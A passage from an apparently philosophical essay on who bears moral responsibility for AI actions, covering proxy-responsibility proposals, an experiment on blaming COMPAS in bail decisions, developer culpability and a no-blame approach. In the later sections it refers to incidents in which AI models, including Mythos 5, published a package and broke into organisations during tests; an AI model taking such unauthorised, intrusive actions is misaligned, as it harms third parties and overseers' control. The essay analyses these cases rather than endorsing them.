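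Other proposals fill the gap by having someone accept responsibility. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes several. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a high-ranking officer could agree in advance to answer for everything an army's robots do, even if the officer has no causal link to what they do. Maximilian Kiener would limit this role to people involved in developing or using the system, who would owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology. In Vallentyne's terms, such arrangements create moral accountability without agent-responsibility, as Dora's promise to pay for the window did.

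### Blame for a bail decision

Ordinary people do not seem to think that only humans can be responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha 2021) reports two online experiments with about 200 Americans each. Each participant considered eight defendants from real cases in Florida, where courts had used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In the first experiment, a human or an AI program advised the judge on bail, and in the second, a human judge or an AI program made the decision. Participants then rated statements about eight kinds of responsibility, for example that the program should compensate those harmed by a new offence.

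| Kind of responsibility | Human compared with AI |
|---|---|
| Having the task, the authority, the skills or an obligation | higher for humans |
| Having to justify the advice or decision | slightly higher for human advisers, similar for decision-makers |
| Causing the outcome | similar |
| Deserving blame, or owing compensation | similar, and low for both |
| Deserving praise | higher for human decision-makers, similar for advisers |

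Lima and colleagues suggest that people blamed humans and programs similarly because they saw both as equally connected to the outcome. That is plausible, but blame and liability received the lowest ratings, so the result may mostly reflect a reluctance to blame anyone. The participants were also younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

None of the statements was about whether the outcome reflected an autonomous choice. COMPAS produces a risk score and can't reflect on anything, so it would not be agent-responsible for a bail decision even if people blamed it. People's willingness to blame a program is therefore weak evidence that the program is agent-responsible. The study also predates agents that work on a task for many hours, and people might judge those differently.

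### Do the developers get off lightly?

Dai worries that attention to the machine's ethics distracts us from the people who made it and the conflicts of interest among them. Dai proposes treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process, and asking who took part in that process and whether it was legitimate. The worry is reasonable, because companies have an incentive to say "the model decided to do it."

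But Mythos 5's choice to publish the package does not cancel Anthropic's choices about how to train and test it, any more than one assassin's shot cancels the other's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' conduct. Studying the models more closely then led the company to admit its training mistake, so in this case examining the models revealed more about what the humans had done. Since Anthropic was investigating itself, it also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

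In one respect, developers are more responsible for a model than parents are for a child. Dai points out that a model's decisions during a task do not normally change its underlying settings. The model therefore has little chance to shape its own character the way Rosa the treasurer may have shaped hers, and its dispositions come from training that the developers chose.

If the company was almost certain to run a risky test anyway, Vallentyne's probability measure could still assign a developer as little responsibility as Victor, but Hiller and Heitzig's measure would not. Anyone who fears that companies will escape responsibility has more reason to object to Vallentyne's baseline than to the idea that a machine might be agent-responsible.

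### Is blame worth preserving?

Gogoshin accepts that AI systems cannot deserve blame and that responsibility gaps exist, but denies that these gaps are unique to AI or very worrying. Human wrongdoers often cannot repair the harm they have done, and we already cope with harm caused by animals and young children without blaming them. Holding people responsible matters because it encourages good conduct and gets harm repaired. Gogoshin argues that we can achieve both in other ways, and that blame often hinders them.

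Gogoshin's main example comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. According to Waller, Toyota once punished individual workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small problems until they grew large. The company later began treating reported mistakes as useful information about the whole process, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller reports a similar change in air traffic control, where errors fell dramatically.

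Gogoshin proposes a system without even forward-looking blame, the kind defended for its good effects, rather than keeping such blame wherever it works. This seems too strong as a general conclusion, since two success stories from well-run organisations don't show that blame is useless between friends or after a deliberate crime. The proposal is more persuasive for AI. Anthropic found that extra training in when to stop reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5, and this didn't require anyone to resent the model.

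Agent-responsibility is compatible with Gogoshin's proposal, because it does not imply that anyone should be blamed. A no-blame system depends on accurate reports of who did what and what they knew. Gogoshin might reply that a record of individual choices still encourages us to look for a culprit instead of a faulty system. The reply is somewhat persuasive if the record covers only the model, but less so if it also covers the people who trained the model, removed its safeguards and set up its test.

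Gogoshin also wants people to exercise control before anything goes wrong. Everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should know how often and how badly it fails, and should agree to its use. The organisations that the Claude models broke into had no say in their use, so the tests would not meet this requirement even if the models were not agent-responsible for anything.
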